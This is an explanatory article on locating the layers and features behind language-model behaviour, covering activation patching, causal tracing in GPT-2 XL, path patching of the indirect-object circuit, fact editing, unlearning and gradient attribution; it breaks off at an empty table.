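# Locating the Layers and Features That Cause a Language Model's Behaviour: Patching, Steering and Transcoders

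## What does it mean for a layer or feature to carry a behaviour?

Localisation is the search for the internal parts of a language model that produce a particular behaviour, such as recalling that the Colosseum is in Rome, choosing a rhyme word in advance or flattering a user. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a neural network's outputs through its internal computation. Researchers mainly either change numbers inside the model while it runs and watch the output, or break those numbers into simpler units and trace how the units affect one another. Either way, they need a description of what is inside the model and an agreed meaning for "this layer carries the behaviour", which people use for at least three different claims.

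### From tokens to a measurable behaviour

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes their standard structure. A lookup table turns each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the initial value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

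Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a "query" computed at the current position with "keys" computed at that position and earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds a correspondingly weighted mix of information from those positions to the current vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The entries in the middle are the neurons. If h is the residual stream entering a layer, and if we leave out a normalisation step, the layer computes

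h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that layers only add to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the sum of everything that attention heads and MLPs have written so far. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. This additive structure makes localisation look feasible, because each component has its own contribution. It also makes localisation difficult, because whatever layer 3 wrote is still present at layer 15 unless something in between has cancelled it.

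To locate a behaviour, researchers first need a number that measures it, called the behaviour metric. Given the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", a competent model continues with "Mary", and a natural metric is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this metric most, because it ignores components that raise all names equally and because contributions to the residual stream translate into it almost linearly. Probabilities are less suitable because a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the logit started. The logit difference can also mislead, since an intervention that only damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement. For behaviours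 spread over whole answers, such as flattery, researchers often need a coarser metric, like the share of answers that a judge marks as flattering, and their findings then concern that metric.

### Directions and sparse features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers work instead with directions, which are vectors in activation space along which a concept or behaviour is thought to vary. They treat an activation h as approximately a weighted sum of concept directions, and measure how strongly a concept is present by projecting h onto its direction. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model encodes many more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. This is possible if the directions are nearly at right angles and only a few concepts are active at once. Both ideas are working assumptions. Barez and colleagues list representations that no single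 direction describes well, and they cite work in which neurons respond to several concepts even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

The usual tool for finding the directions is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on activations from one site in a frozen model. Its encoder converts an activation h into a much longer code z, most of whose entries are zero, and its decoder rebuilds h as Dz. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. In the basic version, training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second keeps most features switched off. Nothing in this objective asks for features that a human can understand, as Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress. People or other models attach the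 labels afterwards by looking at the texts that activate a feature most, and a label may fit those texts while naming only something that correlates with the feature's role. The dictionaries have known faults as well. A feature for words beginning with S may fail to activate on "short" because a more specific feature has absorbed part of its direction. According to Barez and colleagues, fewer than half of the features often recur when researchers repeat the training with a different random seed. (A transcoder is a close relative that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input.)

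### Three claims about layer 15

A researcher who reports that a model's refusal of harmful requests "is at layer 15" may mean that the information is readable there. The evidence is usually a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from layer-15 activations whether the model will refuse. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their worked example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, and argue that a successful probe shows only that refusal can be decoded from the layer. The layer may not compute refusal, since an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the layer-15 activations and the refusal.

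Probes also tend to succeed at nearly every layer, which makes them poor at locating a behaviour. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe had perfect accuracy at every layer of Chameleon-7B, a 32-layer model of images and text, while intervening on a single layer had the largest effect at layer 5. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) found near-perfect probes throughout the Pythia family of models, but pushing activations along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training stage. However, the main test used a rather small push.

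The report may instead mean that changing layer 15 changes refusal, a causal claim that an intervention can support directly. Joshi and colleagues would still limit this claim to the conditions tested. An edit that switches refusal on for one set of prompts does not show that refusal has no other mechanism, or that the edit will work on a new kind of jailbreak.

The strongest reading is that layer 15's own heads and MLP compute that the request calls for refusal. An intervention on the residual stream cannot show this by itself. If a head in layer 4 wrote the decisive information, that information is still in the stream at layer 15, so replacing the stream there replaces it too. The output will then change even if layer 15 did nothing relevant. Supporting this reading requires separating what layer 15 adds to the stream from what it passes on, and showing that what it adds causes the refusal.

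### Total, direct and indirect effects

The terms for separating these contributions come from causal statistics. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first appeared in 2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug's total effect includes everything that follows from taking it. Its direct effect is what remains if each patient takes only as much aspirin as they would have without the drug. Its indirect effect is the change that occurs when patients don't take the drug but are given the aspirin they would have taken with it.

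In a toy network, component A has the value 1 on a clean input, where the behaviour occurs, and 0 on a corrupted input, where it does not. A later component computes B = 2A, and the network outputs A + B, which is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input.

Next, we run the network on the corrupted input but set A back to 1. If we let B recompute from the restored A, it becomes 2 and the output is 3, so the total effect of A is 3. If we hold B at its corrupted value of 0, the output is 1, which is the direct effect of A. The remaining 2 of the total effect comes through B. We can check this by leaving A at 0 and setting B to 2, which gives an output of 2.

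Activation patching does this to a real model by copying an activation from one run into another and measuring the change in the behaviour metric. In the ordinary version, the model recomputes everything downstream, so A would score 3. That score is correct, but it includes effects that B helps produce. To measure what A does alone, a researcher has to hold B fixed.

The meanings of "direct" and "indirect" depend on where one places the initial cause, which causes some confusion in the literature. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought the method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* and placed the initial cause at the input. Given "The nurse said that", their example model assigned "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1, and they defined the total effect as the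 proportional change, about 92.6. They defined a neuron's indirect effect as the change in the ratio when the input still contained "nurse" but the neuron took the value it would have for "man". On this usage, the toy component A has an *indirect* effect of 3, because the input's whole influence passes through it.

### Removal and recovery

In the toy network, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, and putting B's clean value into the corrupted run changes the output by the same amount (a rise of 2) as putting its corrupted value into the clean run (a fall of 2). Real networks are nonlinear, so neither result is guaranteed. Researchers therefore distinguish two tests. Removal, or noising, takes a component out of a run in which the behaviour occurs to see whether the behaviour breaks. Recovery, or denoising, puts the component's clean activation into a run in which the behaviour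 is absent to see whether the behaviour returns. Removal by any means is called ablation, whether the replacement value is zero, an average or a value from another input.

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show why passing either test does not imply passing the other. Suppose two components, P and Q, are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and we apply each test to P alone.

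| Output | Gain from recovering P | Loss from removing P | Removal minus recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| P + Q | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| P AND Q | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| P OR Q | 1 | 0 | −1 |

With an AND gate, restoring P has no effect while Q is still corrupted, so recovery misses a component that the behaviour needs. With an OR gate, removing P has no effect because Q keeps the output at 1, so removal misses a component that is sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for patching and for ablations of a model's weights. In its setting, the effect of a patch depends on how much a component's value differs between two inputs, while the effect of an ablation depends on the component's value on the current input. Neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions.

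Statisticians call the table's last column the interaction, and it can be large in real models. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured it for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of John-and-Mary prompts. One head in layer 9 helps copy the right name to the output. Restoring it in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest gain of any head, but removing it from the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name showed the reverse pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 for removal, but restoring any one of them had almost no effect, because the corrupted prompts contained three different names and so had no repetition to detect. The two tests disagree less when the prompts in a pair are very similar, but they can also disagree much more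 than in this example. In the larger GPT-2 medium, their rankings of the heads had a correlation of only 0.15.

Recovering a behaviour by patching in a clean activation from a late layer doesn't show how much of the computation happened in earlier layers, because the activation already contains their results. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head brings "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's output alone recovers "Prize", although the model could not have computed that output without the head.

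### Decodable but apparently unused: brackets

A task whose correct solution is fully known helps in comparing what can be decoded from a model with what the model uses. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on sequences of nested brackets. Every closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket, which they call the top of the stack. The basic task had 20 bracket types and nesting up to 10 deep. The models matched between 98.2% and 100% of pairs whose brackets were at least ten positions apart.

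The researchers used probes on the residual stream to look for three quantities: the depth of nesting, the distance between tokens in the nesting tree, and the top of the stack. The probes identified the top of the stack perfectly. Predicted depth correlated with true depth at 0.67 in the basic model, and the depth probe explained 71% to 89% of the variance on four harder variants. The probes recovered distance only weakly, with a correlation of 0.35.

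Deleting the depth direction from the residual stream, however, did not lower accuracy in the harder variants. Deleting the two dimensions most aligned with distance did not lower it either, whereas deleting two random dimensions lowered it by about 20 percentage points. The models relied on a second-layer attention connection from each closing bracket to its matching opener, which received about 98% or more of the closing bracket's attention. Masking that connection in the harder variants lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for masking a random connection.

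This is good evidence that a probe can find a variable whose removal from the same place does no harm, but weaker evidence that the models don't use depth and distance anywhere. The models certainly need the top of the stack, yet deleting the probe's direction for it from the residual stream also did far less damage than masking the connection. When Sharma and colleagues instead removed the probe-aligned directions from the queries and keys that the head uses to compute its attention weights, attention to the correct opener dropped by 0.78 to 0.89. They report no comparison with random directions for that test, so the drop may partly reflect general damage, but it suggests that the geometry the probe reads helps to steer attention.

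Patching then located the step at which the needed information arrives. The researchers changed an opening bracket to the wrong type and restored the clean residual stream at the closing bracket, one stage at a time. Restoring it before the second layer's attention recovered essentially nothing, and restoring it afterwards recovered everything. Sharma and colleagues point out that the complete recovery was guaranteed, since all remaining computation at that position depends only on the restored vector. The informative result is the earlier failure, which shows that the opening bracket's type has not reached the closing bracket before that attention step.

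Even this result is specific to particular trained networks. One extra training run from another random seed produced a network with comparable accuracy that did the matching in the first layer's attention. The mechanism also varied among models with the same architecture trained on simple English sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. Masking the second-layer connection from subject to verb reduced accuracy to chance in three of four models. The fourth carried part of the information through the first layer and failed only when both connections were masked.

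## How does activation patching find the layers that matter?

The bracket experiment restored one vector at a time to find the step at which information about the opening bracket arrived. Researchers apply the same idea to pretrained language models, usually repeating the test at every layer and token position. The method requires little more than two prompts and a way to copy vectors between runs, but seemingly minor technical choices can shift or flatten the peaks in the results.

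### The procedure

Suppose we want to find where a model retrieves the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and we save its activations. In the corrupted run, it processes "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome". In the patched run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but we overwrite one activation with the value saved from the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the model recomputes everything downstream. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that every saved activation has a matching position in the patched run.

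If LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the normalised recovery score is

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

With an LD of 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, recovery is 6/8, or 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it restored the clean value. Scores can exceed 1, and they can fall below 0 if the patch pushes the model further towards "Rome".

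The researcher has to choose which activations to overwrite. Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching the residual stream first, then the outputs of individual heads and MLPs, and only then the connections between them.

The choice of prompts matters just as much, because a patch can only reveal activations that differ between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds where the model handles the landmark, while an Italian translation of the original prompt finds where it represents the language. The translation may miss factual recall altogether, since both prompts require the same fact. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" cannot find a component that represents only that the answer should be a country, because that is true of both prompts.

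Researchers can also copy corrupted activations into the clean run. The two directions sometimes disagree about a single component, as the logic gates in the previous section showed, and they also differ in how much of a circuit they uncover. To recover the behaviour, it is enough to restore clean activations in a cross-section, a set of components that together carry everything the rest of the computation needs. This can miss other parts of the circuit, so to check that a proposed circuit is complete, researchers can put corrupted activations into everything *outside* it and see whether the behaviour remains. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow differences between prompts for exploring a model and wide ones for this check, which should vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

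### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used patching to study where a model stores facts, and called the method causal tracing. They collected 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, completed correctly. For example, it completed "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, rather than swapping in a different subject. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, and it lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%.

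They then restored one residual-stream vector at a time. Vectors in the late layers at the last token of the prompt had a large effect, as expected, because the model computes its answer there. The new finding was that vectors in the middle layers at the last token of the *subject* were also influential. Restoring the layer 15 vector at that token raised the probability of the right answer by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the drop caused by the noise.

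Restoring MLP and attention outputs separately tested which components were responsible. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6. Both figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect.

To separate the arrival of information from its processing, Meng and colleagues restored a residual-stream vector at the subject but froze the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention produced no such transition. This suggests that the middle MLPs' processing of the subject matters for recall, and it is stronger evidence for their role than the height of the peak. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs take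 in a representation of the subject and output its properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. Some prompts departed from the pattern. When the model recalled where Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered, for instance, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi" and not "Electric".

The researchers tested this hypothesis by rewriting facts, using a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats an MLP's second matrix, W, as a lookup table that returns a value vector for each key vector. The key k\* is the MLP's neuron activations at the subject's last token, averaged over several contexts. An optimisation finds a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. ROME then sets

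Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ,

where C summarises how keys vary in ordinary text and Λ is proportional to the error v\* − Wk\*. The new matrix returns v\* for k\* while disturbing other stored pairs as little as possible. In tests on GPT-2 XL, the edited model preferred the new answer to the old one on essentially all of the edited prompts and on 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, it preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best around layer 18 at the subject's last token, close to the peak in the traces, and Meng and colleagues took this match as confirmation.

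### Path patching and the indirect-object circuit

In the same year that causal tracing found a region, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to work out a whole mechanism, head by head, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, does indirect object identification, the John and Mary task from the previous section. Over 100,000 such prompts, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other name's on average, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

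With ordinary patching, they could not distinguish the heads that wrote the answer from heads that only influenced them, so they introduced path patching, which changes only what one component sends to a chosen receiver. They first saved a head's output on a prompt with three unrelated names. Then they ran the original prompt and gave the saved output only to the receiver, keeping the other heads in between at their original values. They recomputed everything after the receiver as usual. If the receiver is the final logits, the change in the logit difference is the head's direct effect plus any effect that passes through MLPs.

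Working backwards from the logits in this way, they found the following chain.

- Three "name mover" heads in layers 9 and 10 attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to. Two heads in layers 10 and 11 do the opposite and lower the logit of the name they attend to.
- Four heads in layers 7 and 8 change the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John". What these heads pass on is mostly the *position* of the first "John", and to a lesser extent the name itself.
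- Earlier heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name is a repeat and supply that position.

So the model finds the repeated name, turns attention away from it and copies the remaining one. The full circuit has 26 heads and contains 1.1% of the possible pairs of head and token position.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over prompts with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 0.46, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the original. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the logit differences that remained. For the worst set of heads their search found, the two differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The full model evidently had ways of doing the task that the circuit lacked, including backup heads that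 take over when others fail. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, although the model could not do the task when the researchers removed every MLP after the first layer.

The account did predict a new kind of error. If the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, repeating "Mary" should make it more likely to choose the wrong one. When the researchers inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead. The task is still a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it partly because GPT-2 small gets some of the prompts wrong, scoring 79.7% in that study.

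Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique from single connections to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream. Its output is f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x, and the input reaches it by four routes. We can give each route its own copy of the input:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

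To test the claim that f₁ does not use what f₀ wrote, the researchers can replace x₃ with a different input and leave the other three copies alone. If the claim is right, the output will not change. For a claim about many paths, they replace the input on every path that is unimportant according to the claim. To find the proportion of the behaviour that the claim explains, they divide the average change in the output by the change from replacing the input everywhere, then subtract the result from 1.

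Researchers tried this on induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. In the textbook explanation, a head in an earlier layer marks each position with the token before it, and the induction head looks for the matching mark. An explanation like this can be qualitatively correct but leave out much of a component's effect. In a two-layer model, this minimal account explained only 28.2% of what the induction heads contributed to the model's predictions. Allowing information about the relevant tokens to pass through the other first-layer heads raised the figure to 48.6%.

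### Corruption, metric and window size

Zhang and Nanda repeated both founding experiments with different settings. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they built 145 pairs of prompts and restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. When they corrupted the prompts with noise, they saw a clear peak around layer 16. When they replaced the subject with a different one, the peak almost disappeared. Across window sizes, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as replacement did. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacement produced the sharper peak.

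Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts more than the information they want to remove, because the model never met such embeddings in training. In the John-and-Mary task, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name in clean prompts. Swapping the names left this pattern intact with the roles reversed, but noise split attention between the names at 0.26 and 0.21. After a swap, restoring the four heads that suppress the repeated name brought back the full score. After noise, it brought back only about half. The researchers call this evidence tentative. (A later section covers activations that lie outside a model's normal range.)

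The metric can also change which token looks important. When the subject was replaced, the total effect on probability was 4.33 times as large at the last subject token as at the middle subject tokens, but the effect on logit difference was only 1.22 times as large. The claim that recall happens at the last subject token therefore looks much stronger when the metric is probability. Probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer. If corruption has already cut the probability of "Mary" to 0.03, a patch can lower it by at most 0.03, however harmful the component is.

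Restoring several layers together sharpened the peaks further. Restoring each layer alone produced only a weak peak, at layer 15. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. Joint restoration may keep corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers, or the layers may compute something together that none computes alone. Either way, the peak is an effect of the whole window and can't be attributed to the middle layer alone.

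The choice of token to corrupt also mattered. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the name movers, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three under almost every setting. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens instead of adding noise, measuring the logit difference, and trying single layers before windows of layers. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and patched only in the restoring direction.

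### Counting evidence in Pythia-410M

Most patching studies measure either removal or recovery. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) scored attention heads on both to select them. The prompts contained 200 symbols, a mixture of Bs and Cs, followed by 50 As and a request for an answer. The study compared prompts with 50 Bs and 150 Cs to prompts with 150 Bs and 50 Cs, and measured how far the model's preference shifted between two arbitrary words, "various" and "successful", neither of which was correct. The paper calls this shift the count effect and uses it as a controlled response to locate in the model.

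They intervened on what the heads wrote at the final token of the prompt. If Δ is the normal count effect and Δ_ablated is what remains after setting the chosen heads' outputs to zero, the removal score is

removal = 1 − |Δ_ablated| / |Δ|.

For recovery, they replaced each chosen head's output with its average from the opposite count condition. If this shifts the preference by Γ, then

recovery = 1 − |Δ − Γ| / |Δ|,

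which they averaged over both directions. The formula penalises a patch for overshooting as well as for falling short. A search then added heads one at a time, up to a limit of 12, evaluating each candidate together with the heads it had already chosen. Pythia-410M has 384 heads in all.

| Order of the symbols | Count effect (logits) | Heads chosen | Removal | Mean recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
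| Bs first | 0.239 | 1 | 90.6% | 97.4% |
| Cs first | 1.965 | 12 | 65.5% | 75.9% |
| Alternating | 1.659 | 3 | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Random | 3.184 | about 7 | 86.6% | 82.3% |

Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed only 2.0% to 6.9% of the effect. The chosen sets kept most of their influence on pairs of counts that the search had not used. However, the single-head result concerns a small effect. Three of the four orderings also use fixed prompts, so repeating the runs does not test how the choice of heads would vary with new prompts.

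The heads were also quite specific to the ordering and answer words used to choose them. In a comparison using eight heads per ordering, sets chosen for one ordering and tested on another had recovery scores between −0.84 and 0.89. A negative score means that patching left the model further from the target response than it was without the patch. When Li and colleagues kept the heads fixed and tried 256 other pairs of answer words in each ordering, only 6% of the 1,024 combinations reached both 85% removal and 70% recovery.

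The next experiment tested whether heads found with meaningless symbols also matter for real questions. Each prompt contained sixteen reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and a question about whether more reports supported one state than the other. The two state words appeared equally often, so counting them could not give the answer. The model answered 77.2% of these questions correctly. Removing eight heads chosen only on symbolic prompts with yes-or-no answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for matched random sets and 15.2 for eight heads chosen on the language prompts. In separate runs on a wider set of topics, accuracy fell by 7.4 points in Pythia-410M, 8.6 in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2.

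This transfer is a more demanding test than repeating the original measurement, but it does not show that the eight heads weigh evidence. Both tasks end in "yes" or "no", and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may simply help to produce those words. Consistent with this, intervening on the selected heads at the symbol positions rather than the final token removed at most 5.9% of the count effect. Much of the counting may therefore happen elsewhere, with the heads passing on its result.

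### What does a peak in a layer sweep mean?

A peak in a residual-stream sweep marks the layers in which the information is at the patched position and later layers have not yet used it. The curve rises and falls even if no single layer does anything special. Suppose we corrupt the whole name of a long subject, such as "Space Needle", and then restore the vector at its last token. Restoring it at the very start recovers little, because the earlier tokens of the name are still corrupted. Restoring it in the middle layers recovers more, because the vector then contains whatever the model has assembled about the subject. Restoring it near the end is too late, because attention has already copied the corrupted information to the final token. At the last token of the prompt, by contrast, recovery has to reach 100% by the final layer.

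Finding the computation itself therefore requires comparing results across a component, as with the attention step in the bracket experiment or the frozen MLPs in causal tracing. A peak in a sweep over component outputs is easier to interpret, but it shows only that the component's output differs between the two prompts and that the difference matters at that point in the model.

A flat curve is also ambiguous, because patching might miss a real mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives several possible reasons: the clean activation may not fit the corrupted context, redundant circuits may do the same job, or the behaviour may depend on a subspace spread over several activations. It recommends patching unrelated states as a control, and combining restoration with ablation and new families of prompts.

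The same caution applies to other layer-by-layer measures. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, scored attention heads by how far they combine information instead of preserving it. In Qwen3-8B, the combining heads clustered in the middle layers. But when the researchers computed layer scores from MLP contributions alone, the scores changed gradually with depth, and a pronounced middle region appeared only once they included attention. In another model, Gemma3-12B, removing combining heads reduced accuracy most, removing preserving heads reduced it least, and removing random heads fell in between. This supports the claim that combining heads matter for reasoning, but it doesn't settle exactly which layers form the middle stage.

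### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues found that, averaged over many facts, the layers with strong traces were also good layers to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, already completed correctly. For many of these facts, the trace peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method usually edit. Some peaks were in layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20. They then edited each fact at several layers and measured the increase in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

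A stronger trace at a layer did not generally mean that a fact was easier to edit there. At layer 6, the correlation between trace strength and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success. Adding the tracing result for each fact at that layer raised this to 94.8%.

This may not be a fair test of tracing, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, such as whether the edit carried over to paraphrases. They also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these conditions, the layer alone explained an average of 58.5% of the variance, which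 left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

The largest clear improvement came from an artificial task that copied the conditions of causal tracing by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the right answer anyway. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance, and always choosing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using tracing to choose one.

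Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing and editing measure different things, not that tracing is wrong. They think tracing shows where a representation carries information while the model runs, whereas editing tests which weights can change the output. The layers can differ because each one adds to a shared stream, so an edit at layer 6 can write a new answer strongly enough to override what the model would otherwise have gathered at layers 16 to 20. They also note that tracing was right about the importance of the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Their main experiment used noise, probabilities and five-layer windows, the settings that Zhang and Nanda found can inflate a peak, so it is less informative about more careful forms of patching, though they got the same result when they located facts by setting representations to zero.

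If an edit can succeed away from the place that tracing identifies, a successful edit is also poor evidence that its location is the right one. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this by adapting alignment training to find the best possible edit at a given location. In one example where the evidence from editing looked strong, the best edits at random locations worked as well as aligning the whole model. They conclude that a successful local edit provides little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour. This weakens the confirmation that Meng and colleagues drew from ROME, but not their patching results.

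Researchers still use localisation to guide changes to models. The survey by Zhang and colleagues organises more than 200 papers around the steps of locating a component, steering it and so improving the model. Unlearning, an active area, tries to remove particular knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) partly defends the use of localisation for this purpose. It distinguishes the components that look up a fact from those found by tracing back from the output, and proposes that editing the lookup stage makes unlearning more robust. On this view, earlier methods may have failed because they located the wrong stage.

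Later evidence is mixed. *LACUNA* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which successful unlearning did not depend causally on targeting the parameters that localisation methods had selected. It also points out that nobody knows which parameters of an ordinary model hold a given piece of knowledge. Scoring one attribution method against another would measure only whether the two agree. *LACUNA* therefore chooses which individual parameters will store new knowledge before the model is trained on it, so that localisation methods can be tested against a known answer. A method that does well on planted knowledge could still fail on knowledge that ordinary training has distributed differently.

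Finding the right layer may also not be the main obstacle to unlearning. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and algorithms the same and varied only the model. With all three unlearning algorithms, models that represented the unwanted knowledge more separately from the rest lost it with less damage to the knowledge they were supposed to keep. If two kinds of knowledge share the same directions, knowing exactly which layer holds them is not enough to delete one without damaging the other.

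A map of which components matter in a model may no longer be accurate after further training, because training changes the model's parameters. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that gradient-based methods, which estimate importance without running the interventions, could identify in advance some of the components that would be critical after additional training.

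## Do gradients and attribution scores predict what an intervention will do?

Activation patching requires a separate run of the model for every activation it tests. Patching the residual stream at each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and each token of a ten-token prompt takes 480 runs, which is practical. But Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and most studies need many prompts. Researchers therefore often compute an attribution score, which estimates a component's effect from gradients without running the intervention. These scores go wrong in fairly predictable ways, though some of their apparent errors reflect limits of the interventions that researchers check them against.

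### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed replacing each patch with a linear estimate. Let M be the behaviour metric, which we treat as a function of one activation while the model recomputes everything after it. The activation has the value a in the clean run and a′ in the corrupted run. Putting a′ into the clean run changes the metric by M(a′) − M(a), and a first-order Taylor expansion approximates this change as

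M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a,

where ∂M/∂a is the gradient in the clean run. If a neuron's activation falls from 3 to 1 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimate is −1. For a vector, we multiply matching entries and add the products. The estimate is exact if M is a straight line between a and a′. Otherwise, its error grows roughly with the square of the distance between them.

Two forward passes give a and a′ for every component. One backward pass, which training uses to find how each weight affects the loss, then gives the gradient of M with respect to every activation. Three passes are therefore enough to score all 2.7 billion neurons on a pair of prompts. The gradient includes effects through all the later layers, so each score estimates a total effect on M.

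The formula above estimates removal because it starts from the clean run. To estimate recovery, a researcher takes the gradient in the corrupted run and reverses the difference. The gradient may differ between the two runs, so the two estimates can disagree, as the real tests do.

### Gradient size, activation and difference

People use "gradient attribution" for several different scores. Suppose three components have the following values.

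| Component | Gradient | Clean activation | Corrupted activation | Gradient size | Gradient × activation | Gradient × (clean − corrupted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
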